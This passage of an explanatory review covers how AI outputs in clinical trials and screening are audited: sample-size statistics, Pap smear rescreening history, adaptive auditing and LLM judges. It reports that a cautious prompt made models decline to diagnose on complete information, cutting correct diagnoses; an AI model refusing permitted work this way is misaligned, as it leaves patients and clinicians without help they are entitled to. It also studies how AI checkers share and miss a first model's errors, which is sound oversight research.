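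The software rejected many more patients than it matched, so even with 99% of rejections correct, it could miss a large share of the suitable patients. Two errors in 200 suggest about 14 wrong rejections among the 1,446, although the true number could be anywhere from two to about 50. If it was 14, the software missed about a quarter of the suitable patients. Routine screening had done much worse. In the previous 90 days it had found only one of the 30 patients whom the investigators considered ready to recruit. The software also identified a higher proportion of Black patients than routine screening did, and more people with weak links to heart failure specialists.

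Other, smaller studies have found similar results. In *Translating evidence into practice*, an adapted version of TrialGPT found nine of 11 eligible patients in a group of 149. In a subset also screened by hand, staff found only 36% of the eligible patients, compared with 82% for the software. The software's overall accuracy of 96.7% is a poor measure of missed patients, because a program that rejected all 149 would have scored 92.6%.

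The miss rate can also vary greatly between trials. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested an older model, ChatGPT-4.0, on 124 breast cancer cases. Depending on the trial, the model correctly rejected 83% to 96% of unsuitable patients, but the share of suitable patients it found ranged from none to all. A hospital could not have assumed that a good result on one protocol would carry over to another. The physicians were inconsistent too, though at least one of them recognised 18 of the 19 potential participants.

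### Asking the investigator

Some eligibility errors arise because the record lacks the necessary fact, so a reviewer who rereads it will not find the answer either. Kern cites studies in which 20% to 25% of patients had such records. Kern also reports that a 48-hour delay after a scan showed a cancer progressing was enough for 20% of patients to start another treatment before anyone heard about the trial.

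In his system, TrialTriage, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) extracts seven items from a patient's notes, such as age, diagnosis and liver test results. Fixed rules then classify the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. For an ambiguous case, the system emails the investigator to ask for the missing item, reads the reply and applies the rules again. If the investigator doesn't reply, it sends a second request after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48. At the end, it asks the investigator to approve all the classifications.

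This workload seems manageable. If a trial screened 1,000 patients and a quarter were ambiguous, an investigator who spent two minutes on each email would need about eight hours. Rereading all 1,000 records at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Two minutes may be too little if the investigator has to look up the answer or call the patient.

Kern tested TrialTriage on 90 invented patients with pancreatic cancer, each described by a language model in two or three sentences. All 90 classifications matched the answer key. Five human reviewers averaged 96.7% on 30 of the cases. The researcher also replied to six ambiguous cases as an investigator would. The system resolved four, but the replies to the other two didn't contain the information it needed.

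Kern built the cases from the same seven criteria the software uses, so, as he acknowledges, the perfect score shows that the software follows its own rules. Such rules can fail over small differences in wording. In an earlier run, the system disagreed with the answer key on more than half of one set of cases because its rules accepted "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern changed the rule before the final test. Real notes contain many more variations in wording, and a live system has no answer key to show which ones its rules miss.

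TrialTriage also sends a query only when it detects missing or unclear information. If the notes contain an outdated liver result above the limit, the rules reject the patient without a query. His name still appears on the list of rejections that the investigator approves, but when the list is long, the investigator has little reason to open his file.

### What regulators have accepted

Regulators have accepted AI for measuring endpoints in one liver disease, with a pathologist reviewing every result. Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH) causes fat, inflammation and scarring in the liver. Drug trials measure the disease by scoring biopsies, but pathologists often score the same biopsy differently. PathAI's tool AIM-NASH proposes the scores.

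The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows trials to use an AI tool's liver biopsy scores both to select patients and to measure outcomes. A single pathologist must check that each sample is usable and accept or reject each score. The agency calls the tool a supplement to the pathologist's review and "not a substitute". Usually, two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settles disagreements, so the tool saves work by reducing the number of readers, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

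The agency relied on tests of pathologists using the tool, as they will in trials. Their scores for inflammation and ballooning (swelling of damaged cells), the features on which pathologists disagree most, were closer to the panel's than those of pathologists working without the tool. Their scores for fat and scarring were no worse, within a margin set in advance. The FDA (2025) later approved AIM-NASH in December 2025, making it the first AI tool the FDA had qualified for drug development. The FDA also leaves pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation, and they look at the whole slide as well as the software's scores.

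As of early October 2026, neither agency appears to have qualified software that classifies heart attacks or deaths from hospital records. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe an FDA programme, ISTAND, that covers new technologies outside the usual pathways and could qualify algorithms for assessing endpoints. Vemulapalli and colleagues call for prospective studies first, because their own results, like those from PARADISE-MI and DELIVER, come from trials that had already finished.

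The European decision also covers only the current, "locked" version of AIM-NASH, and a major change might require a new qualification. That condition would be a problem for a system like Auto-MACE, which depends on a commercial language model that OpenAI can alter or withdraw during a multi-year trial. A sponsor could avoid this by running its own copy of an open model. Fu-LLM is built on one, Qwen2-7B, and Shi and colleagues found its answers more stable over time than those of successive versions of GPT-4.

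## How large a random audit must be

When a supplier changes its language model during a trial, or a screening programme leaves most of its scans unread, somebody has to find out how often the software is wrong. A random audit, such as the spot-checks in Price's proposal, can provide an estimate.

A random audit corrects only the errors in the cases it samples, so patients benefit mainly from what the hospital does with the estimated error rate, such as suspending the software.

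The precision of an estimated error rate depends on how many outputs clinicians check, and hardly at all on how many the software produces. To measure an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, clinicians have to check about 1,800 outputs, whether the software has produced 50,000 or 5 million. If the audit is set as a fixed percentage of outputs, small hospitals therefore get poor estimates and large ones check more than they need to.

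### When an audit finds no errors

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the error rate is zero. Suppose a share *p* of all outputs is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen output is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

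*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is 1% for an error-free sample of 300 outputs and 0.1% for one of 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a general formula that allows any confidence level, because small safety studies often need one other than 95%. If the sample contains a single error, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

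A small audit that finds no errors proves little, as a study of trial protocols shows. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) tested their company's software for extracting details such as endpoints and visit schedules from protocols. They scored it against an answer key for 23 protocols. To make the key, one person and two language models each drafted answers, and GPT-5 then chose or combined them and rated its confidence in each result. Two human experts reviewed 24 randomly chosen items and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them.

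For 24 items, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples larger than 30, but the exact formula gives a similar limit, 11.7%. The key could therefore have been wrong on almost one item in eight. The best version of the software scored 87.8% against this key, so errors in the key could be about as common as the software's apparent errors.

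The 24 items also did not include any of the 40 on which GPT-5 was least confident. The experts reviewed those 40 separately and agreed with GPT-5 on 35. Babaeipour and his co-authors estimate that the finished key is about as accurate as one that two people prepared independently by hand. They would have needed a random sample of about 300 items with no errors to show that the key's error rate was below 1%.

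### Rare errors in screening

Missed cancers are far rarer than mistakes in an answer key. In the study of about a million past Norwegian examinations, radiologists had found 107 cancers among the 712,000 scans with the lowest AI scores, or about one in 6,650. If a programme left those scans unread and had a radiologist audit a random 5% of them, the sample of 35,600 would contain about five of these cancers. Reading the sample would take nearly 400 hours at the pace of the German radiologists on scans tagged normal.

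The programme would multiply the five cancers by 20 and estimate that the software had missed 100, which is close to the truth. But a sample with five cancers is compatible with any total from about 30 to over 230. The audit would help five women, but about 100 others would still have an undetected cancer.

At the Norwegian rate of one missed cancer per 6,650 scans, a radiologist would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen scans for a 95% chance that they include at least one missed cancer. A sample of 1,000 would include none about 86% of the time. The upper limit would then be one missed cancer per 333 scans, which is 20 times the Norwegian rate.

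A smaller audit can still detect a serious fault. If a change in the software's scores made missed cancers ten times as common, a random sample of 2,000 scans would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A single breast centre may not have enough staff to review that many, but several centres using the same software could pool their samples. They would also need to compare results between centres, because the pooled average could hide a fault at one of them.

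### When the auditors make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the auditors recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to audits, because reviewers often miss errors.

Auditors who miss some errors will underestimate the error rate, but dividing their estimate by the share of errors they catch corrects for this. If they catch 60% of errors and find errors in 3% of the sample, the true rate is about 5%. The same correction applies to the upper limit on the error rate when auditors find no errors. If the experts who checked the 24 protocol items would have noticed only 60% of errors, that limit rises from 12% to about 20%.

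Auditors also reject some correct outputs, which pushes the estimate up. If *s* is the share of errors they catch and *f* is the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject, then:

Share rejected = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the true error rate gives:

*p* = (share rejected − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and the auditors catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs. In a sample of 1,000, they would reject six wrong outputs and about 20 correct ones, giving a raw error rate of 2.6%. The formula corrects this to the true rate of 1%.

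A hospital can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors, and the rate of wrongful rejections by including outputs that several experts have confirmed as correct. The correction is only as accurate as those two estimates. When errors are very rare, the correction is useless without a better test. If an auditor wrongly rejected one in 100 low-scoring mammograms, the audit would produce about 66 false alarms for every cancer. A breast programme can check these alarms with further scans and biopsies, but an audit of trial eligibility can usually rely only on another clinician's opinion.

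### Rescreening cervical smears

American laboratories have decades of experience with sampled review of cervical (Pap) smears. A technician first checks each slide for abnormal cells. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the laboratory's technical supervisor to confirm every slide that the technician thinks is abnormal. The laboratory must also review at least 10% of the negative slides a second time. It must choose these cases at random, include women at higher risk of cervical cancer, and finish the review before reporting the results.

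The rules also bar technicians from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Within that maximum, the supervisor must set a limit for each technician, based partly on the errors found in the rechecked 10%, and reassess it at least every six months.

A laboratory's false-negative rate is the share of abnormal slides it reports as negative. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the example of a laboratory that screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal. When staff recheck the other 980, they find five more abnormal slides, so the false-negative rate is 5/25, or 20%. CDC treats a rate above 20% as a possible sign of trouble.

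A 10% sample of those 980 slides would give a much worse estimate. There is about a 59% chance that the 98 rechecked slides would include none of the five missed ones, and the laboratory would then estimate a false-negative rate of zero. If the sample included one, the laboratory would scale it up to ten missed slides and estimate a rate of 33%. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes this kind of scaling for a Manchester service that retested a sample of women after three months. For a small laboratory, the estimate is of little use until staff have pooled many months of samples.

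A bigger problem with random rescreening was that rescreeners also missed abnormal slides. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a trial with 25,124 slides. Ordinary manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides it was supposed to catch, more than three times the miss rate of the original screening. It detected 11 cases and reduced the laboratories' false-negative rate by less than 1%.

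With that miss rate, the five errors in CDC's example would imply about 18 or 19 missed slides, and the false-negative rate would be 48% instead of 20%. The 48% is a rough figure, because the 73% miss rate includes the mildest category of abnormality, on which experts often disagree, but the effect on the estimate is large. CDC wrote that only random rescreening could measure a laboratory's false-negative rate, while Renshaw and colleagues concluded that routine rescreening could not measure it. Both are partly right, because a fair estimate requires a random sample and knowing what share of errors rescreening catches.

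### Letting software choose the sample

In Vivo (1996) reports that in September 1995 the FDA approved the AutoPap 300 QC to replace the random selection of slides for rescreening. The machine scored every slide that a technician had called negative and selected the most suspicious ones, about 10%. Staff had as many slides to recheck as before, but the slides were better chosen.

*The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (Patten, Lee and colleagues, 1997) compared the two ways of choosing among 14,914 slides at six centres. AutoPap's 10% contained missed abnormalities at three to five times the rate of a random 10%. It included 35% of all the missed slides and 52% of those with more definite abnormalities. Patten worked for the manufacturer, but AutoPap also did better in the later trial. In Renshaw's analysis, AutoPap rescreening detected 80 cases, against 11 for manual rescreening,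 and cut the laboratories' false-negative rate by more than a quarter.

Other evidence was mixed. *Significant reduction in the rate of false negative cervical smears* (1997) reports that a computer-aided instrument increased the yield of rescreening 5.1 times. A competing system, PAPNET, also found extra cases, but OncoLink's *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*, a commentary on a cost comparison, concludes that they were too few to justify its price. Most women have repeated smears and the disease develops slowly, so a later test often catches what an earlier one missed.

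At the end of 1997, the FDA still allowed both machines only to recheck slides that a person had called negative, according to *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the FDA later approved AutoPap as a first reader that could classify up to 25% of slides as normal.

Another alternative to rechecking a random 10% of slides was to give every negative slide a quick second look. British laboratories did this, and Wales standardised the practice, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. Experts recommended 60 seconds per slide because research had found this at least as good at preventing missed cases as rechecking 10% at normal speed.

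A quick check of every slide can correct more errors per hour than careful rescreening of a sample. If careful rescreening catches 27% of the errors in 10% of the slides, it corrects 2.7% of all the errors. At the fastest pace the American rules allow, 4.8 minutes per slide, rechecking 100 of 1,000 negative slides takes eight hours. Looking at all 1,000 for a minute each takes about 17 hours, so the quick check must catch more than about 6% of all the errors to correct more per hour.

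### Weighting the sample

AutoPap's selection found more errors, but it could not by itself show how many remained in the other 90% of slides. Auditors can find more errors and also estimate how many remain if they sample every group of outputs at a known rate, with higher rates for riskier groups, and weight each error by the number of outputs it represents.

The Norwegian scans show how much this helps. In the study by Hovda and colleagues, only 21 of the 107 cancers were in the lowest-scoring 50% of scans, and the other 86 were in the next 20%. The table compares three ways of auditing 35,600 scans. The correct total is 107 cancers, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated total.

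| Scans from the lowest 50% | Scans from the next 20% | Cancers expected in the sample | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,400 (purely random) | 10,200 | 5 | 45 |
| 15,600 | 20,000 | 9 | 38 |
| 5,600 | 30,000 | 13 | 49 |

Moderate weighting finds nearly twice as many cancers for the same work and makes the estimate somewhat more precise. Heavier weighting finds more cancers but makes the estimate less precise than a purely random sample would. It takes so few scans from the lowest half that each one represents about 91 others, so a single cancer found there would add 91 to the estimated total. A programme that mainly aims to find missed cancers should therefore choose a different sample from one that mainly aims to estimate their number.

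Auditors can also sample more heavily where two models disagree. AutoPap did much the same by picking slides on which its assessment differed most from the technician's. Suppose a hospital has 6,000 unread outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a second model disagrees with 500 outputs, including 50 of the wrong ones. If clinicians check 300 of the disputed outputs and 300 of the others, they will find about 33 errors, compared with about ten in a random sample of 600. They still need to check undisputed outputs, because only those can reveal mistakes that both models make.

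### Checking data from trials

In source data verification, a monitor visits a hospital and compares the entries in a trial's database with the original medical records. For many years, drug companies commonly had monitors check every entry, but they have moved to checking only some. Checking every entry catches copying mistakes, such as a blood pressure of 152 entered as 125, but a few scattered mistakes rarely change a trial's result. A monitor who spends the visit comparing numbers may also overlook a more serious problem, such as a nurse who measures blood pressure incorrectly in every patient.

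In 2013, the FDA encouraged sponsors to adopt risk-based monitoring. Monitors concentrate on the data that matter most, such as consent forms and primary endpoints, and check only a sample of the rest. Staff at a central office compare hospitals to find unusual patterns, and these can lead to an extra visit.

ADAMON, a German study, randomly assigned hospitals in 11 academic trials to extensive on-site monitoring or to a lighter version adapted to each trial's risks. Independent auditors then examined patients' records for serious breaches of the trial rules. The lighter monitoring was non-inferior to extensive monitoring.

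The result supports partial checking of data that people enter by hand, but it applies less well to AI outputs. Typing mistakes are mostly isolated, while a model that misreads one hospital's laboratory reports may make the same mistake for every patient there. Comparing hospitals centrally is therefore at least as important for AI outputs as for hand-entered data, and auditors should sample from every hospital instead of only from the trial as a whole.

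### Waiting for the outcome

Some errors can be found without an audit. If the software misses a woman's cancer, she will probably be diagnosed later, and the programme can then find her earlier scan by linking its records to a cancer registry. This linkage covers everyone screened and doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing anything at the time.

The cervical smear rules require a search of this kind when a woman has a high-grade abnormality or cancer. The laboratory must re-examine any negative smears it still holds from the previous five years. Such searches find many more errors than random checks. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists one state laboratory that found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears, 1.5% of negative smears from high-risk women, and 13.6% of those from women who later had a serious diagnosis. Only the random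 sample can represent the laboratory's ordinary work, but the other two give staff more mistakes to learn from.

Reviewers who know that a patient developed cancer may see signs they would otherwise have ignored. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit that guarded against this by adding two other slides to disguise each negative smear that came before a cancer diagnosis. Three experienced pathologists reviewed all the slides independently, and at least two had to agree on the result.

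The main drawback is delay. Norway counts interval cancers for up to 24 months after a screen. If its programme left the lowest-scoring 70% of scans unread, about 173,000 scans a year would go unread. Based on past rates, these women would have about 152 interval cancers even if radiologists read every scan. The cancers that radiologists would have found could add up to 26 more. Chance alone typically moves a count of 152 by about 12, so a rise of 26 would be only just detectable. The count for one year's scans would be complete three years after the first of them. By then, the programme would have missed about 50 more cancers in the following two years' scans.

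### Auditing continuously

A hospital that wants an earlier warning can audit a few outputs every week, but repeated testing produces false alarms. If staff test a new sample each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, even if the software hasn't changed. If they instead add each output to a running total and repeat an ordinary test every time, they are certain to get a false alarm eventually.

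Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this problem with a method based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that some group of outputs falls below a minimum accuracy. The stake grows when an output is wrong and shrinks when it is right. If the software meets the minimum in every group, the odds are fair or unfavourable to the auditor, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can check the result after every output, stop at any time, and use earlier results to choose the next output.

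Suppose the minimum accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that a group's true accuracy is 66%. After each output, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of that result under the bet, divided by its probability at the minimum:

- Wrong output: 0.34 / 0.17 = 2
- Correct output: 0.66 / 0.83 = 0.795

At an accuracy of exactly 83%, these gains and losses balance, because 0.17 × 2 + 0.83 × 0.795 = 1. If the auditor sees eight errors in 19 outputs, the stake reaches about 20.6, and the auditor can conclude that the software's accuracy is below 83% somewhere. Software with 58% accuracy would make about eight errors in 19 outputs.

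Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. People had already annotated 81 notes for 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An audit that compared only the average accuracy with the 83% minimum would have passed the model and missed its weak categories.

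The auditor in this experiment was a program without access to the questions' categories. It predicted where the model was likely to fail from a numerical representation of each question's text, and updated its predictions after each answer. When it predicted that accuracy in part of the data was below the minimum, it sampled there. Otherwise, it searched more widely among the questions where low accuracy was still plausible. It learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The most successful version also adjusted its bets as it learned and allowed for a period of unsuccessful searching at the start. Across the paper's experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

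A system can pass such an audit because the auditor searched badly. In simulations of a system with a known weakness, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing shows the system is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any weak group that existed. Because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases, the method doesn't estimate the overall error rate. A hospital would still need an ordinary random sample for that.

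The experiments looked for groups of cases that the model handled poorly and that made up at least 5% of the data. That approach is suited to finding a type of note that a model often misreads, but not to finding cancers missed at a rate of one in 6,650 scans. Clever sampling cannot find such rare errors quickly unless something, such as a risk score or a second model, already indicates where they are.

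## Do automated checkers catch what the first model got wrong?

A second model can point auditors to rare errors only if it detects the first model's mistakes. Most studies of LLM judges instead measure how often the judge agrees with clinicians. When errors are rare, a judge can agree with clinicians on almost every output and still miss most of the errors.

### Agreement and detection

Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. A checker that passed everything would agree with clinicians on 98% of outputs but catch no errors. The table compares it with two checkers that find errors. For a checker, sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs it passes.

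| Checker | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Agreement with clinicians | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 99% | 100 | 98 | 98.0% | 0.49 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 160 | 490 | 94.7% | 0.36 |

The checker that finds the most errors has the lowest agreement with clinicians. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The checker that passes everything scores 0, but the one that finds the most errors still scores lower than the middle checker. A hospital choosing between those two needs the sensitivity and specificity of each to weigh 60 more errors caught against 392 more false alarms.

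### What reviews of LLM judges found

Two reviews from 2026 collect the evidence on LLM judges in health care. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covered 134 studies, and Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, covered 49. In the larger review, agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. It depended heavily on the task:

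| What the judge assessed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions drawn from guidelines | 96% |
| Individual facts in summaries of hospital stays | 89% |
| Replies in mental-health counselling | 73% |
| Links between medical terms and standard concepts | 66% |

Li, Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern, with agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, though these figures mix several measures. Physicians also disagree about hard cases, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad judge. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

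The choice of reference standard can affect the result as much as the task does. Li, Li and colleagues describe an automated judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. In another study, agreement was 80%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59.

These figures do not show how many errors the judges caught. A comparison in the larger review comes closer: when Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 after researchers had altered the concepts. A judge with this pattern would look reliable in routine use, when most outputs are correct. Li, Li and colleagues also report that judges sometimes reward fluent writing despite factual mistakes, and that some invent flaws.

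Many studies did little to validate their judges. In the smaller review, 13 studies involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. Of the 49 studies, 36 did not test for any bias, and only one looked for differences by race, gender or income. None tested whether the judge rated the severity of errors correctly or whether its scores stayed stable. In the larger review, only five of the 134 studies had clinical safety and quality as their main task.

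### Two judges, two results

The choice of judge can change how much safer a system appears. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four language models 300 clinical questions each, many with important details removed. Each model answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt telling it to list the missing evidence and avoid a firm conclusion if it had too little evidence. The study focused mainly on overconfident answers, such as a definite diagnosis that the evidence could not support.

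GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged 49.3% of the ordinary answers and 24.7% of the cautious ones unsafe, a drop of about 25 percentage points. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the drop was 13 points. The two models disagreed on 1,162 of the 3,534 answers they both judged, and in 1,147 of those cases GPT-5.4-nano flagged an answer that Claude passed.

Physicians then reviewed some of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. Two physicians agreed with Claude on all 46 disputed answers that they could assess. To measure sensitivity, Afrasyab also picked 72 answers that were more likely to be unsafe, without using either judge's verdict. Three physicians could assess 66 of these, and a majority considered six unsafe. The OpenAI judge flagged all six, but also 27 of the 60 safe ones. Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 55%, but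 with only six unsafe answers, the true sensitivity could be as low as 61%.

Claude's specificity was 98%, but its sensitivity is unknown. It had judged only 44 of these answers, and the physicians considered just one of them unsafe, so a judge that called all 44 safe would also have agreed with the physicians 98% of the time. Claude had also judged all 46 disputed answers safe, and none was unsafe, which is some reassurance. But if those 46 were typical of the 1,147 answers that only the OpenAI judge flagged, the upper 95% confidence limit from the rule of three would be about 75 unsafe answers among the 1,147.

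The gap between the judges also varied by model. It was 54 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5 for Grok 4.3, so a hospital's choice of product might depend on which judge it used.

A system's safety score can also improve because the system has become less useful. On questions with complete information, the cautious prompt cut the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 50%, and for Gemini from 75% to 17%, because the models declined to answer more often. These figures come from another LLM judge, and no clinician has checked them. Still, a developer who tuned a system only for its safety score could end up with one that rarely gives a diagnosis.

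### Judging harm to patients

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* tested an AI judge on sequences of decisions. It replayed 300 cases, mostly heart patients' hospital stays, in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. The judge, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B that was not one of the tested systems, then rated each decision for potential harm.

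Physicians calibrated the judge on a sample of 300 complete sequences with 1,372 decisions. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision independently, and a senior physician settled the widest disagreements. After weighting, the judge considered 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe and the physicians 23.5%, with a kappa of 0.21. From those three figures, one can work out how the two sets of ratings would overlap in 1,000 decisions:

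| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 170 | 330 |
| Judge: safe | 65 | 435 |

The judge therefore flagged about 72% of the decisions the physicians considered unsafe (its sensitivity) and passed about 57% of the rest (its specificity). It flagged more than twice as many decisions as the physicians did. Flagging half the decisions at random would have caught 50% of the unsafe ones. The judge also had each patient's final diagnosis, which a live checker would lack.

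The task is hard partly because many of the failures were omissions. In the hospital cases, the physicians most often faulted the AI systems for leaving out an urgent action, which accounted for 42% of the failures. A checker that compares each statement with the patient's record can confirm that everything in a plan is accurate without detecting that a necessary drug is missing.

The physicians also disagreed with one another. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors, and their kappa on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16. Another group of physicians might therefore have agreed with the judge in some of the cases counted as its mistakes.

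### What happens after a checker objects

Finding an error helps the patient only if someone or something corrects it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* returned to the first decision that the software had identified as an error in a sequence, gave the AI system different kinds of feedback, and let it continue for two more stages. Physicians rated the results for 150 such decisions.

| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next stage | New unsafe problem within two stages |
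|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Told to reconsider, without reasons | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Given a correction and the reasons for it | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling the system to reconsider was no better than saying nothing. Detailed corrections resolved about three times as many errors, and worked equally well as a structured list or as prose. So a checker that blocks an output and asks the same model to try again may achieve little unless it also explains the problem.

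Detailed corrections were followed by new problems more often than bare rejections were, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem. One possible reason is that the system kept following a correction after new evidence had made it outdated. For example, advice to continue a blood thinner on Monday could become dangerous if Tuesday's blood test suggested bleeding. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a bare rejection, so outdated corrections can explain only part of the increase.

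A language model had drafted the corrections. The annotators considered 72% of them clinically valid and thought 9% introduced a new risk. The physicians' ratings confirmed an original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, and in many of the others the original decision probably needed no correction. Among the 84 confirmed cases, detailed corrections still resolved far more errors than bare rejections did, but new problems were also still more common with detailed corrections. A hospital that lets software correct other software would therefore need to check both the corrected output and the decisions that follow it.

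### When two models miss the same thing

A checker can do well in its own tests and still miss the first model's errors. Suppose 1,000 patients have each had a drug reaction that should exclude them from a trial, and the first model and the checker each miss 10% of these reactions. If their misses are independent, both will miss the reaction in about ten of the same patients, or 1%. That number will be higher if the same records tend to cause errors in both models.

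For two models with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is:

Both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If two models each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 5.5% of cases. Of that 5.5%, 1 percentage point is the overlap expected by chance, and the other 4.5 points come from weaknesses the models share. Dividing 5.5% by the first model's 10% miss rate shows that the second model repeats 55% of the first model's misses.

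| Correlation between misses | Patients both models miss | First model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 33 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.75 | 78 | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

If the hospital tested the second model by itself, it would find a sensitivity of 90% in every row. To learn which row applies, it has to test the second model on cases the first one got wrong. The earlier checker, which caught 60% of the first model's errors, would correspond to a correlation of about 0.33.

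Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that a GPT judge may approve a GPT model's mistake because both learned from the same data. This is plausible, and it matters because 27 of the 49 studies they reviewed used only GPT models as judges. But only two of the 49 tested whether a judge favoured outputs from its own model family, so there is little direct evidence from medicine on how strong the effect is.

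Evidence from other fields suggests that using a checker from a different developer helps only partly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on general benchmarks and a résumé-screening task. On one benchmark, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers.

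*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* indirectly tests how well a model checks its own clinical decisions. Two of its AI systems used one underlying model in several roles. Three simulated specialists proposed decisions, a critic listed errors and omissions, and a simulated lead physician made the final choice. The table shows the share of cases in which the LLM judge found at least one potentially unsafe decision before the final stage.

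| Model and cases | Single model | Same model with specialists and a critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Chinese hospital | 44.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Chinese hospital | 92.7% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B, American hospital | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B, teaching cases | 73.1% | 46.3% |

Adding a critic made little difference in real hospital cases, but unsafe decisions were much less common with one in the shorter teaching cases. The comparison is rough because the systems with a critic ran on only half the cases and the judge raised many false alarms. The audit did not test a critic from a different developer, which would have shown whether the shared model was the problem.

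Some results favour combining models. Li, Li and colleagues note that groups of AI judges built on models from several developers had some of the highest agreement with experts, including 90% on the adequacy and safety of lung cancer answers. These groups also worked on well-defined tasks, which may explain part of the high agreement.

A checker that uses a different method may help more than one from a different developer. For example, a fixed rule on kidney function uses the laboratory result, so it should seldom repeat a language model's misreading of a letter. It would still repeat an error in the record itself, as would any other checker that relies only on the record.

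### A trial of software that checked clinicians

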